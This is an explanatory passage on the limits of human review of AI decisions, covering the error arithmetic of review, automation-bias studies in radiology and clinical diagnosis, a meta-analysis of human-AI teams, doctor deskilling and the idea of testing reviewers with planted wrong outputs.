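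Review can increase the number of errors because reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 percent of those mistakes, which is 20 cases, but wrongly changes 3 percent of the 950 correct answers, which is about 28. The total rises from 50 to 58. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct answers the reviewer spoils, review helps only if

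c·e > w·(1 − e)

With these figures, the reviewer would have to wrongly change fewer than 2.1 percent of correct answers. This becomes harder as the model becomes more accurate.

Experiments show that reviewers often miss errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 percent.

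Explanations of a biased model's predictions did little to improve clinicians' diagnoses in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). The 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing problems from descriptions, and were 73 percent accurate without AI. Predictions from a normal model raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, for example one that favoured pneumonia in everyone over 80, lowered it by about 11 points. When clinicians also saw image-based explanations that should have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. The difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

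These experiments were short and included far more bad suggestions than a good product would make. A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

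Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the model's inputs leave out. A doctor who examines the patient may notice symptoms missing from the record, and a loan officer may learn that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs and output has much less to add.

Reviewers can lose their skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed too.

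Organisations can test whether their reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security managers insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and count how many the screeners notice. A hospital or bank could test its reviewers the same way with wrong model outputs, as long as it removed them before they affected anyone. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it does not explicitly require this kind of test.
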